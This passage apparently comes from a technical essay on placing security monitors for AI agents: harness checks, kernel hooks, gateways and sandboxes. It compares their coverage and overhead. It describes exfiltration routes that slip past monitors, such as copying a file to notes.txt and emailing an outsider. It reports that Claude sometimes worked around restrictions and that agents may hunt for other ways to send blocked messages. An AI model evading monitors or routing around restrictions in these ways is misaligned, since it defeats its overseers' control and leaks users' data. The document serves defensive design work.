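| Copies the file to `notes.txt` in the shell, reads the copy and emails an outsider | misses it, because no tool call read the original | misses it, because the mail server is the same |
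| Sends the manager phone numbers that the summary didn't need | misses it | misses it |

Using both monitors blocks the outsider's email and the script, but still misses the email based on `notes.txt`. To block that email, the monitors would have to share information, because the kernel monitor has the correct label for the file and the hook has the recipient's address. Alternatively, the hook could forbid all email to outsiders, which is simpler but also stops legitimate messages. A gateway in front of the email service could also check the recipient, but it would have no record of a file read on the agent's machine.

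### Checking time and model time

Erlingsson and Schneider's first argument for inlining was that switching between a program and a separate monitor takes time. That time matters much less for an agent, because each step already includes a call to a language model. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a model takes 2 to 10 seconds per turn.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Opening a file, added by ActPlane with 32 rules | 6.3 microseconds |
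| Starting a program, added by ActPlane with 32 rules | 67 microseconds |
| FORGE's median check, with 32 agents at once | 720 microseconds |
| One model turn | 2,000,000 to 10,000,000 microseconds |

Even the shortest model turn would be long enough to run more than 2,700 FORGE checks in succession. ActPlane added 1.9 per cent to the time needed to replay a set of agent actions. Compiling the Linux kernel, a harder test because it starts many programs and opens many files, took 6.5 per cent longer with 32 rules and less than 8.4 per cent longer with 100. No rule fired in these tests, so the figures exclude the time an agent spends responding to a refusal.

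### The case for each placement

An in-process check suits an agent that has only typed tools. The check can read the recipient of an email, take the conversation into account and ask the user about an exact message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a formal argument about agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. If a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and does so as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, an injected call can't leak anything that the plan itself wouldn't reveal.

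The proof requires complete mediation. Dongol says a harness achieves this if it checks every call before running it. An unmediated browser breaks this condition, and a shell that can reach the network would too. The rule can also stop useful work. If the customer file counts as untrusted, the agent loses its email tool just before it needs to send the summary.

A gateway suits an organisation that runs many agents built by different teams, because the security staff can change a policy without changing each agent. The gateway protects best when it alone holds the passwords for the remote tools. An agent then cannot use a tool by contacting it directly, just as apps rewritten for Mr. Hide could not reach the address book themselves.

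Agents that run code need a sandbox or operating-system hooks, because no list of tools describes everything a script can do. They need these controls even when there is no outside attacker. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use.

For an agent with both typed tools and a shell, the best arrangement is probably a sandbox that lets the agent reach only a few approved services, plus a check in the harness or a gateway on what it sends to them. The sandbox policy can then be short and rarely change, while the check handles recipients, approvals and amounts. Administrators still have to keep the two consistent. If they approve a new email service in the harness but forget the sandbox, the agent gets a network error that doesn't mention the policy,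 and may use its next few turns to look for another way to send the message.
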